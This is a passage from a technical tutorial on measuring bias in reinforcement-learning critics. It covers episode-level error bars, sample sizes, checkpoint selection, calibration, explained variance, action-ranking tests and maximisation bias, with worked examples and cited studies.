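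SE(b) = (1/N) √[ m/(m − 1) × Σᵢ (Sᵢ − b nᵢ)² ]

where the sum runs over the m episodes. When all lengths are equal, this reduces to the calculation above. Apart from the small-sample factor m/(m − 1), it is the clustered standard error that Miller recommends for related questions. On a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the naive one.

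Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the right choice of clusters depends on how the researcher drew the sample or assigned the treatment, not only on which outcomes are correlated. In a critic test, the tester draws episodes and takes whatever steps they contain, so episodes are the natural clusters. But if the 50 episodes take place on five maps and the conclusion is supposed to hold for new maps, the sample contains only five independent units.

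### Resampling whole episodes

The t interval assumes that the per-episode averages are roughly normally distributed. The bootstrap, a resampling method unrelated to bootstrapped training targets, avoids this assumption. The tester draws m episodes with replacement from the m test episodes and recomputes the offset. After 10,000 repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results give a 95% interval. The same method works for the normalised offset, as long as each repetition recomputes both the offset and the average return.

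Each bootstrap draw has to take a whole episode. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) compared resampling episodes with resampling individual transitions on a small grid world, where the true distribution of errors could be simulated. Resampling episodes closely reproduced that distribution, while resampling transitions gave an irregular and incorrect one. The task there was estimating a policy's value from stored data, but the dependence between steps within an episode is the same.

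*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends the bootstrap by default, and the t interval if a plot of the data looks roughly normal. Neither method can account for events missing from the sample. In the robot example, ten deliveries have a 35% chance of including no failure. Each episode then has an average difference of +0.43, so both methods give a zero-width interval at +0.43, although the true offset is +1.34.

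Patterson and colleagues found the same problem in real training results. About 5% of DQN agents did very badly on a simple navigation task, so a sample of ten agents had a 60% chance of containing none of them. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in that case. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against normal-approximation intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points and shows that clustered versions of these intervals can fail too.

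A plot of the per-episode averages shows whether one or two episodes account for most of the offset. If they do, the test needs more episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event at least once, the tester needs 59 episodes if it happens in 5% of episodes and 299 if it happens in 1%.

### How many episodes to run

To get a 95% interval of b ± h, the tester needs about

m = (1.96 × s / h)²

episodes, where s is the standard deviation of the per-episode averages. A pilot of about 20 episodes gives a rough value for s. With s = 12, as in the example:

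| Desired interval | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| ±3.4 | 50 |
| ±2 | 140 |
| ±1 | 550 |
| ±0.5 | 2,200 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many episodes. Scoring more steps within each episode helps very little, because the differences at neighbouring steps are nearly identical. If running the critic takes a lot of compute, scoring only every tenth step loses almost no precision.

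Detecting an offset takes more episodes than you would expect from the interval alone. If the true offset is 4, the interval from a 50-episode test will exclude zero slightly less than two-thirds of the time. Raising this to 80% takes just over 70 episodes. It is important to fix the number of episodes beforehand, because a tester who checks the interval after every episode and stops as soon as it excludes zero will find offsets in perfect critics far more often than 5% of the time.

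Comparing two critics or two agents can take fewer episodes than measuring each one separately. If two critics estimate the value of the same policy, the tester can score both on the same episodes. Subtracting one critic's difference between estimate and return from the other's cancels the return, so the gap between their offsets is the average gap between their estimates, with no noise from the returns. The tester still needs the returns to tell which critic is closer to the truth. To compare two agents, the tester can give both the same starting states and analyse the difference for each pair of episodes. Miller recommends this for language models that answer the same questions. Pairing reduces the error bar whenever the two agents tend to do well or badly on the same cases.

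### Variation between training runs

The interval from 0.6 to 7.4 applies to one trained agent, so it is the right interval if that agent will be deployed. Random initial weights and random experience lead to a different critic in each training run, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote". A claim that an algorithm produces critics that overestimate therefore needs several training runs with different seeds.

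Chen and colleagues used five seeds per method. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the offset varied widely between seeds for SAC with 20 updates per environment step, but much less for their own method, REDQ. The result of testing a single SAC agent could therefore have depended heavily on the seed.

For a claim about the algorithm, each training run counts as one observation. Suppose five runs have offsets of +4, +9, −1, +6 and +2. Their average is +4 and their standard deviation is 3.8. With five observations the t multiplier is 2.78, so the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 8.7. If each offset comes from 50 episodes and has a standard error of 1.7, most of the variation in offsets comes from real differences between runs. Even with unlimited test episodes, the standard error of the average would only fall from 1.7 to about 1.5. More training runs would reduce it much further, but they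 take far more compute.

Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports 20 training runs of every baseline on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval for the final score fell from about 90% of the average score with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five, and improved little after that. But the hardest tasks still had intervals of about ±30% with 20 runs, because training occasionally failed. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first few runs happened to agree. These figures are for scores, but a small sample can make offsets look consistent in the same way.

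A bootstrap can include both sources of variation. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which compares training methods for language-model agents, resamples the training runs first and then the test items within each selected run. It uses three runs and acknowledges that the intervals are only approximate. Sampling three runs with replacement allows only ten combinations, so the bootstrap gives little information about other possible runs.

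Comparing two algorithms takes even more runs. If the standard deviation across runs is σ, detecting a difference Δ with 80% probability takes about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² runs of each algorithm. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to language models whose accuracy varies by about 5 percentage points between runs. Detecting a gain of 5 points requires 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points 44, and a gain of 2 points about 99. With the standard deviation of 3.8 from the example above, detecting a difference of 4 between two algorithms' offsets would take about 15 runs of each.

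Testing many tasks makes false positives more likely. Among 20 perfect critics, one will on average have a 95% interval that excludes zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests the Bonferroni correction, which for 20 critics means using 99.75% intervals.

### Testing only the best checkpoint

Performance often rises and falls during training, so researchers commonly report the best checkpoint. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of language-model training, choosing the best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed point in training raised the average score by 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. Some of such a gain can come from checkpoints that are actually better, and the rest is luck in the measurements.

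The previous section showed how this luck makes a perfect critic appear to underestimate returns if the tester reuses the episodes that selected the checkpoint. Choosing a checkpoint by its measured offset is also misleading. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true offset of +4, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 1.7. The lowest of the ten measurements will be about +1.4 on average. Someone who reports only that checkpoint will conclude its critic is nearly accurate, although it is no better than the others.

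New episodes remove this bias with a moderate amount of extra computation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly modify a language-model program and keep the version that scores best. After 19 rounds, scoring the original and final versions on 64 unused items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 used in the search. This removed the bias in the reported gain and reduced the gain's typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

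New episodes don't guarantee that the choice was right, however. Patterson and colleagues note that testing a selected configuration with many new seeds gives an accurate result for that configuration, but doesn't show whether bad luck ruled out a better one. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found that both common choices, the final policy and the best of those evaluated periodically, could be considerably worse than the best policy reached during training. They recommend using separate validation episodes to choose the policy, within a fixed computing budget.

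The offset of a selected checkpoint applies only to that checkpoint, since the critic may have been much less accurate earlier or later in the same run. To describe the critic over the whole of training, a tester should also measure the offset at checkpoints fixed in advance, such as every 100,000 steps, and report all the offsets.

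## Reading the errors beyond their average

An offset near zero can come from an accurate critic or from one whose errors cancel. The table below extends the two-action example from the first section to two states that occur equally often in the test. The actor always takes the action with the higher estimate.

| | State 1, action A | State 1, action B | State 2, action A | State 2, action B | Actions taken | Offset |
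|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | | |
| Uniform critic | 109 | 107 | 105 | 103 | A, then A | +100 |
| Uneven critic | 7.8 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 2 | B, then A | 0 |

The uneven critic overestimates the action taken in state 1 by 1.2 and underestimates the one taken in state 2 by 1.2. Its offset is zero, but its errors make the agent lose 2 points of return on every visit to state 1. The uniform critic's errors don't reduce the return. Adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change SAC's random actor either, because its action probabilities depend only on the differences between estimates.

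When the critic's errors differ between states but not between actions, bootstrapping turns them into errors between actions one step earlier. They can therefore affect the actor, even though it only compares actions within one state. Suppose action A leads to a state that the critic overestimates by 10, and action B leads to one that it values correctly. With γ = 0.9, the training target for A is 9 too high and the target for B is right.

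### The spread of the errors

Reporting the spread of the errors goes back to REDQ. Chen and colleagues argued that the standard deviation of the differences between estimate and return matters as much as their average. They compared three methods on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid), with five seeds each and 20 critic updates per environment step instead of SAC's usual one. At intervals during training, they ran test episodes with the current policy and computed the mean and standard deviation of the normalised differences.

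| Method | Average error | Spread | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDQ | Small, steady underestimation | Low for most of training | Fastest |
| Ensemble with a plain average in the target | Slightly nearer zero than REDQ on Ant | Higher than REDQ | Better than SAC on Ant and Humanoid |
| SAC with 20 updates | Fluctuating, slightly nearer zero than REDQ on Humanoid | High | Poor on Ant and Humanoid |

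A tester who looked only at the average error would have preferred the plain ensemble on Ant and SAC on Humanoid, but each learned more slowly than REDQ on that task.

The spread of the errors is less closely related to learning than the table suggests, however. Chen and colleagues also trained SAC on Ant with 1, 5, 10 and 20 updates per step. The mean and spread of its errors grew with the number of updates, but its scores improved slightly at 5 and 10 updates and became much worse at 20.

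Part of the relation may also run the other way, with a poor policy causing a large spread. The spread includes chance variation in returns, and a robot that falls at unpredictable moments has more variable returns than one that walks steadily. Normalising by the average return adds to the effect, because errors with a standard deviation of 10 count as 10% for an agent whose average return is 100 but as 50% for one whose average is 20.

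Li, Wang and colleagues averaged the returns from 20 continuations of each state-action pair, which cuts the variance due to chance to a twentieth. Their method's errors also had a low spread on Ant and Humanoid, and its final score on Humanoid was about twice REDQ's. Its average error drifted from underestimation to overestimation during training without hurting performance, which again suggests that the average is a poor guide to learning.

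Later studies report conflicting results about the spread. Wang, Sudun and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms*, found a pattern like REDQ's. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network, using either the current batch's statistics or running averages from earlier training. When the critic used batch statistics while the actor learned from it, training failed, and the normalised error had a much higher mean and variance than with running averages. Because both rose together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

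Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), however, could not link the spread of the errors directly to learning performance in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*. They followed the REDQ procedure with five episodes per measurement, scored the first 350 steps of each, and trained ten seeds per method. The spread fluctuated widely for every agent, including those that learned well. On a task where a simulated dog has to stand up, one agent had a low spread and still didn't learn reliably. The researchers turned instead to the growth of the critic's weights as an explanation. Yet in *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025), a shorter paper on the same method, they write that large and highly variable errors can often be linked to poor performance.

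A high standard deviation in the errors is a reason to look further, but the agent may learn poorly even when it is low. The standard deviation also pools all visited states and covers only the actions taken, so it doesn't show which estimates are wrong or whether the errors change which actions the agent chooses.

### Calibration plots

A critic is calibrated if predictions of a given size match, on average, the returns that follow them. To check this, the tester sorts the scored steps by estimate, divides them into groups of equal size, and plots each group's average return against its average estimate. The points of a calibrated critic lie on the diagonal, apart from noise. Resampling whole episodes gives each point an error bar. With five groups, a critic with an offset of zero might look like this:

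| Average estimate | Average return | Estimate minus return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | −20 |
| 30 | 40 | −10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 60 | +10 |
| 90 | 70 | +20 |

A regression of return on estimate summarises the plot with an intercept and a slope, which are 0 and 1 for a calibrated critic. Here the intercept is 25 and the slope is 0.5, so when two estimates differ by 10, the returns differ by only 5 on average.

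A slope below 1 means that the estimates vary too much. Random error in the critic is enough to cause this. If the value errors e are unrelated to the true values, the slope is

b = Var(Q^π) / [Var(Q^π) + Var(e)]

so errors that vary as much as the true values give a slope of 0.5. The states with the highest estimates are then disproportionately those with positive errors. Luck in the returns widens the error bars but doesn't change the expected slope. A slope above 1 means that the estimates vary too little, which can happen with language-model critics whose estimates stay nearly flat.

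The highest estimates in the plot matter most, because the actor is trained to choose actions with high estimates. Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, made a similar plot for critics that score how well an action fits a goal, such as a location in a maze. Singh sorted the scores into ten groups and, within each group, averaged a measure of progress that is higher when the goal is fewer steps away. For critics trained only to tell reachable goals from unrelated ones, progress levelled off or fell in the highest groups. The scores of a critic trained on Bellman targets still tracked progress in those groups.

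Replacing each estimate q with 25 + 0.5q would remove every error in the table, but it wouldn't change which action has the highest estimate, because the correction preserves their order. As Singh points out, the same holds for any correction that always maps a higher estimate to a higher one. In SAC, halving the estimates would make the actor more random, because the entropy bonus would be larger relative to them.

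A calibrated critic can still make a second kind of error, which is failing to distinguish states with different values. Suppose a critic estimates 50 for two equally common states whose true values are 30 and 70. Their average return is 50, so the critic is perfectly calibrated, but each estimate is off by 20. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also separates calibration error from this second kind, for targets built from the reward and the estimate for the next state. Recalibration can remove a systematic error shared by states with the same prediction, but it can't recover the information needed to tell those states apart.

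### Why not to group by realised return

Turning the plot round, to show how accurate the critic is when the agent does well or badly, makes even a perfect critic look wrong. It groups the predictions by a single realised return, and the groups with high returns contain more good luck. In the delivery robot example, the true value at the handover is 9, so a perfect critic predicts 9. That prediction appears to be 1 too low in the successful episodes, where the return is 10, and 9 too high in the failed ones, where it is 0.

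The same thing happens in a regression of estimate on return. A perfect critic has an expected slope of Var(Q^π)/Var(G), which is below 1 whenever the returns contain luck. A tester might wrongly conclude that the critic rates good situations too low and bad ones too high.

To group states by true value, the tester can run two independent sets of continuations from each state, using one set to assign the state to a group and the other to measure the error.

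### Explained variance

PPO libraries commonly log a figure called explained variance. *Le Critique* (2026) defines it as

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

where V is the critic's estimate. A value of 1 means that the estimates account for all the variation in returns, and 0 means that they do no better than a constant. The figure can also be strongly negative. Because it uses variances, it ignores any constant offset, so a critic that is exactly 100 too high everywhere can still score 1.

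Explained variance depends on the calibration slope b. Expanding the variance in the numerator gives

EV = (2b − 1) × Var(V) / Var(G)

which is positive only if the slope exceeds 0.5. The critic in the calibration table has a slope of exactly 0.5 and therefore an explained variance of zero, although its estimates clearly carry information. If its returns have a variance of 400, replacing V with 25 + 0.5V raises the explained variance to 0.5.

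Luck limits how high the score can go. Across the delivery robot's three steps, the true values have a variance of 2.17 and luck adds 7.40 to the variance of the returns, so a perfect critic scores 2.17/9.57 ≈ 0.23. The example critic, which overestimates by 1.34 on average, scores 0.19. So a score of 0.2 could be poor in one task and close to the best possible in another.

Common implementations calculate the logged explained variance on training data, and if λ is below 1, the "returns" they use include some of the critic's own estimates. Using complete returns from held-out episodes avoids both problems. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains language models to use search tools, measures explained variance on held-out episodes every 50 updates. The larger model's critic passed 0.60 after about 100 updates and ended at 0.79, while the smaller model's took about 150 and ended at 0.76.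 For each model, the new training method overtook ordinary PPO as its critic passed 0.60.

Low explained variance during training can be a useful warning. *EVPO* (2026) reports that PPO on the puzzle game Sokoban had a poor critic by this measure, large, erratic policy updates and a low success rate. Learning was faster and steadier when the critic was trained for a while before the actor. But explained variance and performance can move in opposite directions. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) describes a temporary drop in explained variance when agents first manage to land a simulated craft, because success takes them to states that the critic hasn't learned yet. In *EasyPPO* (2026), one method's explained variance stayed positive while its performance on a search task declined.

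### Good forecasts with wrong action values

Explained variance is a poor measure of how well a critic compares actions, because most of the variation in returns usually comes from the state the agent is in. Suppose true values vary between states with a standard deviation of 20, and the two available actions in each state differ by 1. A critic that ignores the action and predicts each state's average explains more than 99.9% of the variance in true values, but it can't rank the two actions. *Digi-Q* (2025), which trains agents to operate phones, found this problem in one variant, whose Q-values barely changed with the action.

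In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) measured how much the two abilities can differ. Eight firefighting agents share one reward, and each has 20 possible actions. The critic predicts the team's return for every action an agent could take. An action's credit is its predicted return minus the average predicted return over all that agent's actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. This is the advantage from the first section, applied to one member of a team.

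Moghaddasi saved eight moments from simulated fires and, for each agent, replayed each of the 20 actions 16 times to the end of the episode. Four trained critics predicted the return of the actions taken with an R² of 0.91 to 0.95, but their errors in credit were 9 to 16 times as large as those from assigning every action zero credit. Random variation in the replays inflates the measured credit, so these ratios are too low. They rose to between 20 and 42 with 64 replays per action at earlier moments in the fires.

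In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, but the critic still gave some actions more credit than others. The critics also ranked the actions almost identically for ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft, just as they had before training. One reason is that training supplies a return only for the action taken. Moghaddasi proves that if nothing else constrains the critic, a perfect fit to those returns leaves the values of all the other actions undetermined.

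### Testing the ranking of actions

The direct test is to force alternative actions from the same state:

1. Save the simulator's full state at moments drawn from held-out episodes.
2. List candidate actions for each state, such as every action in a small set or several samples from the actor.
3. Force each candidate, then let the policy run to the end of the episode. Repeat with new seeds, using the same list of seeds for every candidate.
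4. Average the returns for each candidate and compare their order with the order of the critic's estimates.

Sharing seeds exposes the candidates to the same luck, which partly cancels when the tester subtracts one return from another. In the wildfire simulator, where one step can be run with and without an agent's action to measure its effect, the variance of the difference was 934 times larger with independent seeds. The benefit shrinks over a long episode as the runs diverge. For one critic, Moghaddasi couldn't establish the order of the actions even with 256 shared-seed replays per action, and so grades only the size of the credit. A tester can check for this problem by splitting the continuations in half and seeing whether both halves rank the actions similarly.

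Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. The tester should calculate τ within each state and then average the results, because a correlation across all states mostly measures whether the critic separates good states from bad ones.

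Regret, the true value of the best candidate minus that of the critic's choice, is also worth reporting. Suppose four actions are worth 10, 9.9, 5 and 1, and the critic swaps the first two in its ranking. Then Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67 and the regret is only 0.1. If the actions are worth 10, 4, 3 and 1, the same swap gives the same τ but a regret of 6.

Singh's results show why a critic's ranking of actions needs a separate test. Critics trained to recognise reachable goals did so almost perfectly on eight tasks, scoring 0.96 to 1.00 where 0.5 is chance. Singh then had them rank 64 candidate actions for the same state and goal in a maze, and compared their rankings with those of an ensemble of separately trained value networks. Their τ was at most 0.41, compared with 0.90 for the critic trained on Bellman targets. The ensemble also learned values, which may have favoured that critic,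 but the same critic also did best on a simpler problem where the values were known exactly. Its regret there was 0.08, against 0.57 for a random choice and 0.64 to 0.98 for the other critics.

When Singh ran the chosen actions in the maze, the differences in return were much smaller. The critic trained on Bellman targets beat a random choice by 0.012 and the best of the other critics by 0.007, which is too close to tell the two critics apart. Each test changed only one action before the same policy took over, which limits how much any choice could affect the return.

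A critic that ranks actions only modestly well can still be useful when it influences every step. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, tested a PPO critic on household tasks in a text environment. They forced different actions from the same state, estimated each action's chance of success from three continuations, and checked whether the critic's values for the resulting states put the actions in the same order. The critic ordered 57% of 195 pairs correctly. It was right on 53% of the half of pairs with the smallest gaps between its values, and on 71% of the quarter with the largest gaps. Yet when the critic chose among four sampled actions at every step, the success rate was 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote.

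With only three continuations per action, the observed order of two actions is often wrong. If the actions succeed 60% and 40% of the time, and the tester drops ties, even a perfect critic would agree with the observed order in only 75% of cases. The critic's 57% agreement should be judged against a similar ceiling. The critic correctly ordered 11 of the 12 clear-cut pairs, in which one action succeeded three times and the other failed three times.

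If the simulator can't be reset, a tester can check whether the critic prefers actions from successful episodes to altered versions of them. *RankQ* (2026) does this for a robot that stacks cubes. Critics trained with CQL and Cal-QL, two established methods for learning from stored data, reliably ranked successful actions above random or heavily distorted ones, but did less well against slightly distorted ones, which are closer to the choices an actor faces. This test takes less work, but it assumes that the altered action is worse without running it.

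### Breaking the errors down

Even when the tester can't force alternative actions, grouping the ordinary test results by situation can show where the critic is wrong. Suppose a robot spends 5% of its steps on stairs, where the critic's estimates are 40 too high, and 95% on flat ground, where they are 2.1 too low. The average error is 0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 2.1 = 0.005, which is close to zero because the two errors nearly cancel. To measure the error on stairs, the tester has to use only the results from stairs.

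It is useful to group errors by room, map, speed or distance to the nearest training data. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrated the effect of distance by fitting curves to exact true values at a limited set of states. The errors were larger where the sampled states were further apart. A more flexible curve passed through every sample but was less accurate between them, so a perfect fit at the training states did not guarantee accuracy elsewhere.

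Grouping errors by phase of the episode can reveal those that build up through bootstrapping. The delivery robot's critic is 0.5 too high at the last step, 1.5 at the middle one and 2.01 at the first. Scoring only the start of each episode, as Palenicek and colleagues did, avoids problems with the time limit but misses errors in later phases. For tasks of variable length, the tester should count steps from the start. Counting back from the end uses information that wasn't available at the time, since an early end may itself be bad luck.

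Each group needs its own error bar. If only three of 50 episodes reach the stairs, the result for the stairs rests on three independent observations. It is also best to choose the groups before looking at the errors, because some of many small groups will show large offsets by chance.

Splitting the results by success and failure has the same problem as grouping by return. Even a perfect critic will overestimate in the failures and underestimate in the successes. To check whether a failure reflects a real error, the tester can go back to a state shortly before the failure and run new continuations. If the robot's critic estimates 9 before a failed handover and 18 of 20 new attempts succeed, the failure was probably bad luck. If only four succeed, the value of that state is about 2, and the critic's estimate was about 7 too high.

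## What it means when estimates exceed returns

If a critic's estimates exceed realised returns and the tester has ruled out the test itself as the cause, the usual explanation is maximisation bias. An agent that chooses actions by their estimated value tends to choose the ones its critic overrates. But a critic can also overestimate because the policy has recently got worse, training reused too little data too many times, the training data lack the actions the actor chooses, or the environment has changed. Follow-up tests can help distinguish these causes.

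### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a state has ten actions, each worth 100, and the critic's estimates have random errors between −1 and +1 that average zero. The estimate for a randomly chosen action is then right on average. But Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN, uses the highest of the ten estimates in its training target, and the highest estimate nearly always has a positive error.

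The size of the bias is easy to work out. If m independent errors are spread uniformly between −ε and +ε, they divide that interval into m + 1 gaps, which are equal on average. The largest error lies one gap below the top, at

ε − 2ε/(m + 1) = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

and discounting makes the target too high by γε(m − 1)/(m + 1). This result goes back to Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, who identified systematic overestimation as a prime reason why Q-learning often failed with neural networks and similar approximators. It is an upper limit, because it assumes that all the actions are equally good.

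With ε = 1, m = 10 and γ = 0.99, the target is about 0.81 too high. Bootstrapping then passes the excess on to earlier states. If every update along the way adds another 0.81, the total excess is 7.7 after ten updates and 51 after a hundred, and it approaches 0.81/(1 − 0.99) = 81. Errors of at most 1 could therefore nearly double an estimate whose correct value is 100. The excess seldom grows that large in real training, because some actions are clearly better than others and new data correct some of the errors.

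The errors don't have to be uniform or independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues considered a state where all actions have the same true value and the errors sum to zero but aren't all zero. If the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least

√(C/(m − 1))

whether the errors come from noise, an inflexible network or anything else. Uniform errors between −1 and +1 have a mean square of 1/3, and for ten actions the bound is then 0.19. The bias is this small only if nine actions are 0.19 too high and the tenth is 1.73 too low. The bound falls as the number of actions grows, but the typical bias rises. For uniform errors it is 0.33 with two actions and 0.82 with ten, before discounting.

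The same effect occurs wherever people choose between options by estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in decision analysis, where a company might choose the project with the highest estimated profit. In one example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, and this still holds in the 2007 correction to the paper's simulated figures.

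A case with two actions shows how much the gap between true values matters. The errors are again uniform between −1 and +1.

| Gap between the true values | Chance of picking the worse action | Highest estimate minus the best true value | Highest estimate minus the chosen action's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

An offset test measures the last column, because the agent receives the return of the action it chose. When the gap is 1, half of the 0.17 comes from the one in eight cases where the agent picks the worse action.

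### How an actor produces the same bias

DDPG, TD3 and SAC don't compute a maximum over actions. Their actors move towards higher estimates in small steps, so it isn't obvious that the bias carries over. Fujimoto and colleagues showed in their 2018 paper that it does under certain conditions. They compared two small updates of equal size from the same actor, one following the critic, as in training, and the other following the true values, which are unknown in practice.

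Suppose a robot has two motors. Extra torque on the first raises the true value by 3 per unit, and extra torque on the second has no effect. The critic estimates the first effect correctly but estimates the second at 4 per unit. With a step of length 0.1, an update based on the true values adds 0.1 to the first motor's torque and nothing to the second's. An update based on the critic adds 0.06 to the first and 0.08 to the second.

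| Update follows | Gain predicted by the critic | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| The true values | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The critic | 0.50 | 0.18 |

If the critic was accurate before the update, it is now 0.32 too high for the new action. The general argument has three parts:

1. The critic rates the actor that followed it at least as highly as the one that followed the true values (0.50 against 0.30).
2. In truth, the actor that followed the true values is at least as good (0.30 against 0.18).
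3. If the critic doesn't underestimate the actor that followed the true values, it must overestimate the other one, or at best value it correctly.

The first two parts require small steps, because a slope describes a function only near the point where it is taken. The third assumes that the critic does not underestimate to begin with. If the critic had started 1 too low everywhere, it would still be 0.68 too low after the update.

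The error doesn't always move upward either. If the critic credited the first motor with only 1.5 per unit and the second with nothing, the actor would move in the right direction, but the critic would predict a gain of 0.15 where the true gain is 0.30. More generally, if the critic's slope is the true slope g plus an error e, an update of α(g + e) changes the critic's error by about

α(|e|² + e·g)

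The first term is never negative, and the second averages zero if the slope errors are unrelated to the true slopes. An upward drift is therefore expected on average, but a critic that consistently understates the benefit of better actions can drift downward.

The argument also concerns the value of taking the new action once and then following the old policy, whereas an offset test follows the new policy throughout. In a task that never ends, a gain of 0.18 at every step is worth 0.18/(1 − 0.99) = 18. The critic has raised its estimate by only 0.50, so the test would show an offset of about −17.5 until further training raised the estimate. While a policy is improving, the test can therefore miss the bias that the policy's updates create.

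*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) tested the role of the maximum by adding zero-mean noise to the estimates used in training targets. When the target took the maximum over actions, the estimates converged to values above the optimal ones. A target that averages over the policy's own actions is less biased, because the noise cancels. But the noise was added only when the target was calculated, so the policy hadn't chosen its actions to suit that noise. In ordinary actor-critic training, the actor has already learned from the critic's errors, and those errors may not cancel at the actions it prefers.

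### How the critic and the actor mislead each other

Once the actor has moved to an overrated action, the critic's next targets include that action's inflated estimate. In the motor example, the target for the preceding step becomes about 0.32 too high (0.99 × 0.32). The actor then learns to choose actions that lead to states where the overrated action is available, even if those states are worse than the alternatives. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which a poor critic rates a poor action highly and the next actor update reinforces that action.

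New experience can break the loop. When the agent takes the overrated action, the reward and next state are worse than the critic predicted, and training lowers the estimate. Whether the offset grows depends on whether the actor finds new errors faster than new data correct the old ones. This also explains the Hopper result from the first section, where estimates converged with a fixed policy but diverged with a learning actor and fast-moving targets.

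Some overestimation helps an agent explore, and many algorithms add a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this optimism from maximisation bias, which appears after the critic has updated its estimates and can favour actions the agent has nothing useful left to learn about.

### The first large measurements

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN on Atari games and plotted its value estimates for six of them, with six random seeds per game. At regular intervals during training, they ran 125,000 evaluation steps and averaged the highest action-value estimate at each step. After training, they ran the best policy from each run and averaged the discounted return from every state it visited. At the end of training, DQN's estimates were consistently above these returns.

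In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so large that plotting them required a logarithmic scale. DQN's scores in those games fell as its estimates began to rise. The timing doesn't prove that overestimation caused the fall, since unstable training could produce both the rising estimates and the falling scores. A comparison with Double DQN provides stronger evidence. Double DQN changes only the training target, using one network to select the next action and another to value it. Its estimates were much closer to the returns, and its learning was far more stable.

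*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reports that DQN overestimated to some degree in all 49 Atari games tested, but that this didn't always make its policy worse. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

Fujimoto and colleagues made a similar early measurement for actor-critic methods. They trained DDPG for a million steps on Hopper and Walker2d. Unlike van Hasselt and colleagues, they tested the current policy throughout training. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes, which followed the current policy from states in the replay buffer. DDPG clearly overestimated on both robots.

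### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find large offsets, especially in agents that control many joints. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the value error of TD-MPC2, which learns a model of its environment, an actor and a critic. TD-MPC2 chooses its actions with a planner, which uses the model to simulate several steps ahead and the critic to estimate the return after that. But the critic's training targets are calculated as if the actor chose the actions. The researchers therefore ran the actor without the planner for 100 episodes and compared the average return with the critic's estimate, averaging the results over three seeds.

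| Task | Numbers controlled at each step | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, Slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, Run | 61 | 2,159% |

On the last task, the critic's estimate was more than 22 times the average return. Measuring the overestimation relative to the return exaggerates the differences between tasks if the actor's returns are very low on the hard ones. But the overestimation persisted throughout training.

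TD-MPC2 can still perform well on some tasks when its critic's estimates are far above the realised returns. Lin and colleagues explain that the planner adds up several predicted rewards before it uses the critic, so its choices depend less on the critic than the choices of an actor working alone.

TD-MPC2's critic has also underestimated returns, but in episodes controlled by a different agent. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a test in which BMPC, a related agent with a much stronger policy, controlled a simulated running dog while TD-MPC2's critic estimated the returns. When TD-MPC2 had been trained without its planner, the critic greatly underestimated them and gave almost the same value to every episode. The underestimate was much smaller with the planner included in training. The paper attributes the error to a lack of high-return experience in training. However, even a perfect critic for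 TD-MPC2's own weaker policy would underestimate BMPC's returns, so this result doesn't contradict the overestimation that Lin and colleagues found.

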